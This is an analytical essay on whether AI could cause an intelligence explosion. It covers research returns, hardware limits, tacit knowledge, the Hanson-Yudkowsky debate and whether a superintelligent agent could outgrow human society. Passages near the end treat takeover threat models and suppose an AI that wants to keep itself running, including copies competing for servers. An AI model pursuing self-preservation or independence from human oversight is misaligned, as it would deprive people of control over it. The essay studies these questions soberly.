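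Evidence that gains depend on scale suggests that small experiments may not be enough, because an invention as important as the transformer can look modest on a small model and researchers might discard it. But Gundlach and colleagues detected that the transformer's advantage grows with scale using only small models, by measuring several sizes and comparing the trends. Their result supports Davidson's view that good experimental design can replace some computation, although they already knew which invention to look for.

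#### Diminishing returns

Philosophers have also defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, often by assuming that a more intelligent system would be proportionately better at designing its successor. Thorstad argues that the claim needs much stronger evidence than they have offered. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving only because the industry spent far more on research. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not prevent this decline, because it comes from the difficulty of the problems themselves.

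Thorstad also expects bottlenecks in software, because the parts of a program that cannot run faster limit the speed of the whole. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may cause temporary spurts of growth for the same reason. AI is likely to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making low-level code run efficiently. But code that already achieves half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast, after which progress depends on work that AI has not accelerated.

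These arguments are strong reasons not to assume that an explosion must follow once AI can do AI research. They do not show that an explosion would fail to happen, because AI that does research also increases the total research effort. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Whether it does depends on the return to research, λ/(1 − φ), which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

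If labour and compute are substitutes, the return has to exceed 1. The published estimates that Tadepalli collects are close to this threshold, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4.

With an elasticity of 1, the return has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of compute, because only the labour part of research effort grows. This threshold is 2 if labour and compute have equal weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds, which raises the threshold to about 3. Davidson thinks returns would be comfortably high enough at an elasticity of 1, but none of the central values reaches 2. His view depends on AI researchers becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous, which adds to the growth in cognitive labour.

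#### How strong the feedback is now

Tadepalli distinguishes two conditions the loop must meet. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and the computation needed for tasks it can already do must fall quickly enough. Each condition holds if a return calculated from recent growth rates exceeds 1. The first return is 3.45. The second is 1.07, because efficiency has been growing only slightly faster than research staff. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs from plausible ranges.

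Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 per cent probability. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Gundlach and colleagues found that some efficiency gains do not depend on scale. If only those gains continued, efficiency would grow about 9 per cent a year and the return would be about 0.1, although their figure is for training, not inference. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute about that bottleneck.

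Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much each improvement in AI currently helps research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research, the increase in research effort per index point, and the index points gained per unit of logarithmic growth in efficiency. They put the first at 1 and the third at about 6.5, so each index point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent to reach that threshold.

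Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, and on a 16-point rise in the index since February 2025. Meeting the threshold over the same period would have required a roughly eleven- or twelvefold gain. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the feedback weaker still. But they also think the effect per point is rising, so an average since February 2025 would understate its present strength.

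### What the laboratories report

The laboratories have since published new figures on AI-led research, all from their own measurements. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far Claude had automated each. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Tadepalli points out that outsiders cannot check the figures because Anthropic published only overall shares and withheld the list of tasks and their ratings.

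In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. By this it means a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

Claude's share of research tasks does not measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the gain would be at most 1.8-fold, according to the ceiling formula given earlier with an elasticity of 0.5. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, so either Claude also helps a great deal with work that people lead, or the engineers overestimated its effect. Technical workers in a wider survey by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold,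 which were also their own estimates.

The figures nevertheless show that AI's role in research is growing quickly. To connect them to the feedback loop, a laboratory would have to measure how much total research output rises with each new model when staff and compute stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and compute, which would also give much better evidence on whether one can substitute for the other.

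### The supply of chips and memory

The dispute over fixed hardware matters less if the hardware supply keeps growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that growth would fall to threefold at most, and to less if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

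Chip supply depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory these processors use. A new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. An agent that designed a better chip would still have to wait for production capacity, and the wait would be longer if the design needed new manufacturing equipment.

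Memory can limit the number of agents even when there is spare processing power. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone takes 13 of them. Many agents can share one copy of the parameters, but each also needs memory for the text it is working on, which grows as tasks get longer. In late 2025, demand from AI data centres contributed to a shortage that sharply raised the price of memory for ordinary computers, because the same companies make memory for both.

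Better software can reduce the memory each agent needs, for example by storing parameters with less precision or discarding text the agent no longer needs. As with energy, developers may use the freed memory for larger models or longer tasks. More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop that could accelerate progress even if better algorithms alone could not. It is slower than the software loop because factories and data centres take time to build.

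## Inherited knowledge, unwritten skill and new experiments

An agent with enough chips and power still needs knowledge. Suppose it has to grow wheat on unfamiliar land. It can easily learn about crop rotation from a textbook. A farmer who has worked there for thirty years may know which corner floods in a wet spring, but the agent can use that knowledge only if the farmer shares it. Nobody knows how a new variety will do in that soil until someone plants it, which takes a growing season no matter how intelligent the planter is.

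### Knowledge inherited from other people

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet claims that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He gives the example of a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have learned only one language, with fewer than 5,000 words, and would never have learned to read. He concludes that improving the brain alone achieves little, just as speeding up a conveyor belt does not make the rest of a factory work faster.

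Research on cultural evolution supports much of this. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans spread across the world because groups accumulate knowledge over generations, and that individuals are nearly helpless without it. Some of the evidence comes from explorers who failed where local people thrived. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) describe Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, food for three years and an extensive library. Ice trapped the ships off King William Island in September 1846. According to *Franklin expedition lead exposure*, 105 men abandoned the ships in April 1848 and walked south, and none survived.

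The Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". To eat in winter, a Netsilik hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, feel its shape with a curved piece of antler, lay a wisp of down across the opening and wait, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dogs, and then completed the passage.

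Franklin's men differed from the Inuit and from Amundsen's party in more than skill, which complicates the comparison. Lead from tinned food may have weakened them. There were also 105 of them, whereas the Central Inuit lived in small groups because the land was poor even by Arctic standards, and Amundsen had only six companions. Franklin's crew might have starved even with Netsilik skills. Henrich himself, in an interview with Maclean's, blames Franklin's refusal to consult people he thought ignorant. Still, intelligent men with a good library did not learn to catch enough seals in two winters of desperate need, although the people who could have taught them lived nearby.

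Some inherited practices would be hard to work out by reasoning because their benefits are invisible. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a paper on cultural evolution, points out that amounts of cyanide too small to taste still do serious harm over the years. A cook who skipped half the work would notice nothing wrong and might reasonably decide that the rest was unnecessary too.

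Grace makes the same point by comparing Alice, an imaginary genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in the United States today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the world. Bob's power comes mostly from the intelligence of the people who lived between Alice's time and his. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of things such as tools. Alice has more intelligence, and Bob has far more techne.

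None of this shows that an AI system would be in Alice's position. A language model trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and one trained on the anthropologists' accounts would have the detail about the wisp of down. Grace's best guess is that AI systems would easily outdo people at extracting what humanity knows. Heylighen (2026) adds in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that models also absorb much that writers never state outright, such as which considerations matter to a question.

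Written knowledge is therefore a requirement that need not remain a dependency. Once a model's parameters contain a textbook's contents, the model can go on using them even if the author dies and every printed copy burns. Undiscovered knowledge is different, and a result in evolutionary theory helps explain why. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) describes a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers in which some individuals learn from experience, at some loss of fitness, and others copy. Copiers do very well while they are rare. As they become common, fewer individuals notice when conditions change, and copying spreads until it is no more beneficial than learning for oneself. The population ends up no better off on average than if nobody had copied.

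Copying raises a population's average fitness only if it makes individual learning easier or lets each generation build on the last. Likewise, AI systems that only absorbed what people had written would fall behind as the world changed, so people or AI systems must keep investigating it.

### Whether a better brain could outgrow its inheritance

Chollet argues that if intelligence alone gave people power, those with exceptionally high IQs would have far more of it than they do. Similarly, Grace roughly estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Yudkowsky replies that humans differ too little for this to prove much, since their brains are all about the same size and share one design. He argues that Chollet's reasoning would also imply that humans can't reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket.

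This is a good objection to extrapolating from IQ, and a similar one applies to economists' estimates of substitution, which also come from a narrow range. But the comparison with chimpanzees supports Yudkowsky's side less than it seems to, because humans differ from chimpanzees in how well they learn from one another as well as in how well they reason, and the comparison cannot separate the two. People with modern brains also lived for tens of thousands of years without building rockets.

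Another of Yudkowsky's examples supports Chollet's point rather than his own. Yudkowsky says that someone in 1517 could not have recognised the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He offers this as a smaller version of the gap between a human and a chimpanzee. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017 and lacked only the five centuries of physics accumulated since.

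Yudkowsky does better against Chollet's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Chollet appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over every possible problem. MIRI's reply points out that almost all of those possible problems are patternless, and the real world is not. It illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. If the coin has landed heads M times and tails N times, a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

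(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule initially gives heads a probability of 1/2, which rises to 5/6 after four heads and no tails. Suppose the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Someone who has inherited that fact predicts as well as possible from the first flip. A person with only the rule gets close to 73 per cent after a couple of hundred flips, but could have learned the bias of any other coin just as easily.

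In this example, inherited knowledge saves the learner a couple of hundred flips. If flips are quick and easy, a good general learner barely needs that knowledge. If each flip is a clinical trial that takes three years, the knowledge is more valuable than anything else the learner could have. Chollet and Yudkowsky argue mostly about how powerful a mind could be, but much of their disagreement depends on how hard it is to get observations. Yudkowsky comes close to this point when he says that needing some experience does not mean needing a lot, and that an AI might need three days where a person needs three decades. That is logically fair, but it leaves open which problems an AI could learn to solve with so little experience.

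Yudkowsky grants that progress depends on more than thinking. He guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, and they had computers but no new physics or biology experiments, progress in AI might speed up only 50-fold. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who commented on the dispute in 2017, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have changed history. But Barak thinks that even a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough. He also rejects Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear, because scientists use each new tool and theory to find the next.

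### Learning without human examples

The best evidence that a system can do without inherited knowledge comes from games. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, began by studying a large archive of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules. It played against itself for three days and became far stronger than any human. The art of Go is the kind of accumulated culture that Chollet describes, which no individual could reinvent alone, yet AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why another system could not do the same with the art of reasoning or scientific research.

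In those three days, AlphaGo Zero learned from about 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. A computer can apply the rules of Go perfectly, and the final position always shows who won, so computation could produce as much accurate experience as the system could use. The same approach suits other closed domains, where a computer can generate problems and check the answers without consulting the outside world. Examples include chess and writing a program that has to pass a fixed set of tests.

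Few practical problems are closed in this way. An engineer can simulate a chemical plant, but the simulation is only as accurate as the measurements behind it, and an agent that trains in a flawed simulation may learn tricks that work only there. Protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is a case in between. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky asked why a superhuman AI should not be able to solve it. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them, which bears out his optimism about what AI could do. But AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about half a century, so it relied on the kind of inherited knowledge that Chollet had in mind.

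### How much a little data can reveal

An agent could also reduce its need for experiments by learning more from each observation. Yudkowsky defends this possibility in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one each second. People read the changes as binary digits, and after a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a flat picture of a world with five dimensions. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and then a third, which reveals how objects in that world accelerate. By the fifth picture, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

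Yudkowsky argues that people use evidence inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

He accepts that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Picking out one of a billion equally likely theories therefore takes at least 30 bits, because a billion must be halved about 30 times to reach one. A single photograph contains millions of bits, so this limit alone hardly constrains anyone. But 30 bits are enough only if every bit is new and relevant, since repeated or unrelated data rule out nothing.

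*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, argues that most real data fall far short of the limit for those reasons. After twenty frames of a falling apple, the twenty-first adds almost no information. Frames of two apples would even be slight evidence against Newton's law of gravity, because the apples fall side by side without visibly moving closer to each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but with a force of only about 3 × 10^-12 newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes each apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the eighteenth century, but only by building a delicate balance around heavy lead balls and shielding it from air currents.

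Evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to obtain. Through long and precise observation, astronomers found an extra rotation in Mercury's orbit of about 0.01 degrees per century. During an eclipse, they photographed starlight bending by about 0.0005 degrees near the Sun. In the same post, the physicist asks readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass and consider how a superintelligence might infer general relativity from them, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity.

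Commenters on the post defended Yudkowsky. One argued that Einstein's theory may be about as simple as Newton's when written as an equation, though much harder to calculate with, so a superintelligence would have no reason to treat Newton's as the default. Another suggested that apples and grass could not exist without chemistry, which narrows down the possible laws of physics. These are reasonable defences of what Yudkowsky literally wrote, since he claimed only that Einstein's theory would be under consideration. But an agent that wants to build something has to know which of its candidate theories is true.

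The story also supports pure thought less than its moral suggests. Its people use all of their existing mathematics and physics to interpret the pictures, and they have ten years to think between pictures. When they gain access to the aliens' internet, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens had. Even then, they need someone in the aliens' world to mix chemicals from vials that arrive by post.

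The physicist acknowledges that real AI systems have far more than three frames to work with. Scientists have published millions of papers, of which one person can read only a tiny fraction, so a capable system could probably find much that the people who took the measurements overlooked. This would postpone the need for new experiments in some fields. The delay would be shortest where nobody has yet measured anything relevant.

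### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is unwritten skill that people pass on through practice. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss how much it would matter to AI systems that had to run an industry. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

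Something like this has happened on a small scale. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated population in north-west Greenland. As Boyd and colleagues recount, the survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears for about 40 years. They remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them how, the Polar Inuit adopted the tools at once, and their population grew.

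The Polar Inuit were few and had no written instructions, whereas in Lee's case the rest of humanity would have billions of people and a large technical literature. But chip-making involves far more knowledge, divided among far more specialists. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* describes a mathematical model in which specialised guilds may let a culture hold more knowledge but also make that knowledge easier to lose. The paper suggests that the Norse settlement in Greenland, which had several thousand people at its height, may have been too small to sustain its specialised way of life once it lost touch with other Norse populations.

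Cotra replies to Lee that AI systems would already have the knowledge, because companies would train them to do skilled technicians' jobs, which are profitable to automate. Cotra also argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could recover any missing knowledge by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first, and improving by trial and error.

The strength of the first reply depends on access to recordings and on incentives to make them. A chip maker would have to record what its technicians do, including how they deal with faults that occur once in several years, and it might not let anyone else train on the recordings. AI systems would then depend on the company instead of the technicians. Clara Collier, who chaired the discussion, points out that the incentive is also weaker for the many suppliers further up the chain. Automating a leading chip factory could be worth billions,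 but the same factory may rely on a valve or a solvent from a small firm whose methods nobody has a reason to record. Cotra expects systems with broad skills to handle such cases, so for these she is in effect relying on her second reply.

A case from the nuclear weapons industry suggests what recovery by trial and error involves. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material called Fogbank, last produced in the 1980s. Few records remained, and almost everyone who had made it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was not right. They eventually found that the original had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even perfect notes from them would not have mentioned it. The engineers succeeded, as Cotra's reply would predict, but it took them years.

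Greater intelligence would reduce the number of trials such a search takes, but not the length of each one. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory. If a team had to see the finished chips from each attempt before planning the next, 20 attempts would take five years. In practice, the team could test many steps separately, in hours or days, and run many variations at once, so the search might take much less time. How much less would depend largely on how many faults appear only in finished chips.

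AI systems do have one clear advantage over the Polar Inuit. In its reply, MIRI notes that every new human has to learn from scratch, whereas a computer can copy what it knows. If one AI system learned to correct a fault, thousands of others could have the same skill the same day, and losing any one of them would hardly matter. A population of AI systems would therefore mostly need to learn each tacit skill only once, with further learning whenever the machines or materials changed.

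### What only measurement can supply

For some questions, better reasoning reaches a limit quite early and only better measurement goes further. The clearest cases are chaotic systems, in which small differences grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If the forecast begins with an error e and becomes useless when the error reaches E, it is useful for

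T = 2 × log2(E / e) days

Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately divides the error e by a thousand. Since a thousand is about 2^10, this extends the forecast by ten doubling times, or 20 days. A millionfold improvement adds 40 days. The real gains would be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms double within hours and then spread to larger ones. For this reason, many meteorologists think nobody will ever forecast daily weather in much detail more than a few weeks ahead.

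A more intelligent forecaster can still correct faults in the equations and better estimate the starting conditions from existing instruments. After that, it needs more instruments to improve further. Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than humans can.

AI Impacts, the research project Grace co-founded, argues in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos puts some predictions beyond any intelligence. It has also used pinball as a simpler example. If each bounce off a round post multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to more than two centimetres in 12 bounces, after which no player, however intelligent, could predict where the ball would go.

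Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. A driver cannot foresee each gust of wind but can keep the car on the road by steering against it. An agent could control many chaotic systems in the same way, though it would need continuous measurements and some means of acting on them. Averages are also often predictable even when details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

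People may be hard to predict for similar reasons. Grace describes a possible future in which uncertainty limits AI systems to plans only slightly more complicated than human ones. Heylighen argues more broadly that no physically possible computer could evaluate every outcome of an action in an open environment, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. That is true, but, as in chess, an agent does not have to examine every possibility. It only needs plans that work better than those of its rivals, who face the same uncertainty.

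Random variation makes measurement necessary even without chaos. In the coin example, an estimate of the bias is typically off by about three percentage points after 200 flips. Reducing the typical error to one point takes about 2,000 flips, and a tenth of a point takes about 200,000. Medicine has the same problem. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a one in four chance of including anyone who is harmed. For a 95 per cent chance, researchers need about 30,000 patients. If no one was harmed in the smaller trial, no analysis of its data can make up for the missing case.

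An agent that understood the body well enough might use the drug's chemistry to predict the harm, or know which patients to test. That would reduce the testing needed, but the understanding would have to come from earlier measurements. Grace mentions medicine as a field where science would not become very fast even in a golden age of AI research, because thinking is not its main bottleneck.

### Recent results in mathematics and science

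If these distinctions are right, AI should advance fastest in fields where a computer can check the answer. Results from 2025 and 2026 broadly fit this prediction. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI, the best score was about 5 per cent when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems.

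In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. In mathematics, unlike in Go, the model began with centuries of human work, but it needed no laboratory to extend that work.

Laboratory science is harder to judge, as a dispute over an enzyme system shows. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group's account is right, at least part of the apparent discovery came from the group's own work. Claude may still have contributed something new, but determining how much would require separating what it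 had been told from what it worked out for itself.

Open-ended research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running and what they show. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. A lack of laboratory equipment cannot explain these failures, because the agents could run the experiments themselves on computers. The skill they lacked may be partly tacit, since researchers mostly learn what makes a result convincing by working with other researchers. But two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have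 both released stronger models since.

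## Whether one powerful agent could do without a society

People learn much of their judgement from one another and rely on one another for most of what they eat, wear and use. Aristotle explains cities by this reliance in the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC. He argues that a household cannot supply everything its members need, a village can supply more, and only a city comes close to self-sufficiency. He adds that anyone self-sufficient enough to need no community must be a beast or a god.

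Some writers expect a superintelligent AI to outgrow its need for others and become something like Aristotle's self-sufficient god. Whether it could depends on what people gain by working together and how much of that a machine could provide for itself.

### What people gain by working together

Adam Smith begins *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a workshop in which ten men made pins. One drew the wire, another straightened it, another cut it, and so on. Together they made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, whereas Smith doubted that an untrained man working alone could make 20. He gave three reasons for the difference. Workers become more skilful at a task they repeat, they lose no time moving between tasks, and they are more likely to invent a machine for a task they think about all day. The men did not need different talents to begin with. Smith thought a philosopher and a street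 porter were much alike as small children, and that most of the later difference came from their occupations.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argues that a central planner could never collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because much of it is what individuals know about local details that soon change, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers across the world use less tin even if they never hear about the mine.

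In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase explained why firms exist even though prices coordinate work so well. Managers inside a firm give orders instead of bidding for each hour of work, which reduces the costs of finding out prices, negotiating and writing contracts. A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally would cost as much as buying the same thing outside. Large firms eventually reach this point because their managers make more mistakes as they have more to oversee.

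### What would change for an agent that can copy itself

Most of Smith's reasons for dividing labour weaken if workers can copy themselves. Once one copy has practised a task, every later copy can start with that skill. An agent can also change jobs in seconds by reading different instructions. Copies would probably still specialise somewhat, because an agent whose working memory is full of a factory's fault reports has less room for anything else. But any copy could take over another's job by reading its notes.

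Hayek's argument holds up better, because a copy shares the original's memories only up to the moment of copying. After that, a million copies watching different machines would learn different things. If each wrote 1,000 tokens of notes an hour, a central copy would receive a billion tokens an hour, a thousand times what fits in a working memory of a million tokens. It could read summaries, but these would leave out many of the local details that Hayek considered important. It could also let the other copies make their own decisions, in which case the agent would be organised much as Hayek thought a society should be.

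Coase's argument suggests that organisations of copies could become much larger than human firms. Negotiation and supervision are expensive largely because people have conflicting interests, and copies with the same goal would have little reason to bargain or cheat. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies similar reasoning to present systems, using research on how firms grow as a guide to scaling groups of agents. It recommends comparing the benefit of each extra agent with its cost, including maintenance. However, cheaper internal organisation is no reason to make everything internally, since even a very large firm buys whatever others can make more cheaply.

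Copies of an agent might not fully share goals. If the agent wants to keep itself running, each copy will want to keep itself running, and those goals conflict when only one server is left. Copies that continue learning from different work may also come to want different things.

Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If an agent answers a fifth of yes-or-no questions wrongly, a majority vote among five such agents is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time when they err independently, but 20 per cent of the time, as often as a single agent, when they all make the same errors. An agent that wants its work checked therefore has some reason to consult minds unlike its own.

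### Hanson and Yudkowsky on growing in isolation

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world while taking little from it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and later exchanges. Hanson put the chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent.

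#### Hanson's case against self-reliance

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that develops tools for improving its own tools. It sells almost nothing and keeps its best work secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He thinks the nearest real case was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help improve one another. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed without becoming radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because good tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

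Hanson had made the general argument in a 1999 essay, *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means economic self-sufficiency). Living cells make most of what they need, and small tribes once did too. Hanson suspects that people still picture the future in terms of such tribes because they have not accepted how much they now depend on strangers. For example, some futurists expect self-sufficient colonies in space, although a colony in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants one. He grants that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but small groups that trade are also improving and remain far ahead.

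An isolated AI project would have to outpace a world that is also improving and pools its discoveries. Hanson lists several things that stop one competitor from pulling far ahead. If firms buy inputs from each other, the winner's suppliers share in its gains. Information leaks, and rivals that use the same standards can easily apply what they learn.

#### Yudkowsky's case for local growth

Yudkowsky replies that improvements would be hard to share between AI systems. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple when they first see one, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. An improvement to one system's code may also be useless to a system with a different design. Improvements would then stay within the project that made them, which could use them to make more.

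Yudkowsky also expects a capable AI to have much of the division of labour within itself. The human brain has specialised parts that pass information to one another, and any one human skill draws on many of them. He compares an AI that matches people only at biology research to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. A system that could do such research could also learn many other jobs, so it would have less need for outside specialists. He thinks it would need little data, which a few programmers, and later the internet, could supply.

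Hanson answers that almost every new technology starts out in many incompatible forms and then settles on a few standards, and that groups that share improvements usually beat those that start from scratch. He adds that automation does not imply self-sufficiency, because different groups could automate different stages of production and ship parts to each other. Yudkowsky points out that computers had not developed this way. Sending information was extremely cheap, yet a typical computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. This example is weaker now, since most people who use AI send their requests to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

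#### Speed and historical precedent

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about how much the AI would have to grow. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to claim that within about a week an AI could multiply its total capacity by more than 10^20, roughly the difference between much less than one person and the whole world. Yudkowsky said this misrepresented him. He expected some years of ordinary development, then an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold, by which point the AI could build advanced nanotechnology. He added that his argument would still hold if the rapid phase took two years. Hanson replied that if others noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it.

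Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which past events were relevant, and each relied on too few to settle much. According to Hanson, the growth rate of the world's overall capacity has jumped only three times in the past few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He says the gains were spread more evenly each time, and he attributes all three jumps mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. Yudkowsky thinks the closest precedents are the start of natural selection and the appearance of the human brain, because each was a new kind of process for producing designs.

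Developments since 2008 have supported Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Hanson insisted that AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knew, and language models did so by training on human writing. But he admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts by hand, whereas the successful models learned such facts from raw text, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky was also right that one system could do many different jobs.

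The barrier he saw to sharing has turned out to be lower than he thought. Models with different designs cannot simply exchange parameters, but they can exchange text, and a developer can use distillation to pass many of one model's skills to another. Unlike UberTool, leading AI developers also buy chips and electricity from the wider economy and sell access to their models to help pay for them. A later and much more capable system might need less from outside, but it would have to start out dependent on that economy.

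### Copies as a workforce

Grace argues that people who worry about a single superhuman AI often compare it with the wrong thing. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, working on it. Grace therefore does not expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person to produce better weapons by itself, since the work would need about a hundred thousand times as much labour as it could supply. Grace accepts that an outstanding individual can make a large difference to a particular project, and that the argument does not rule out rapid progress by many AI systems working together.

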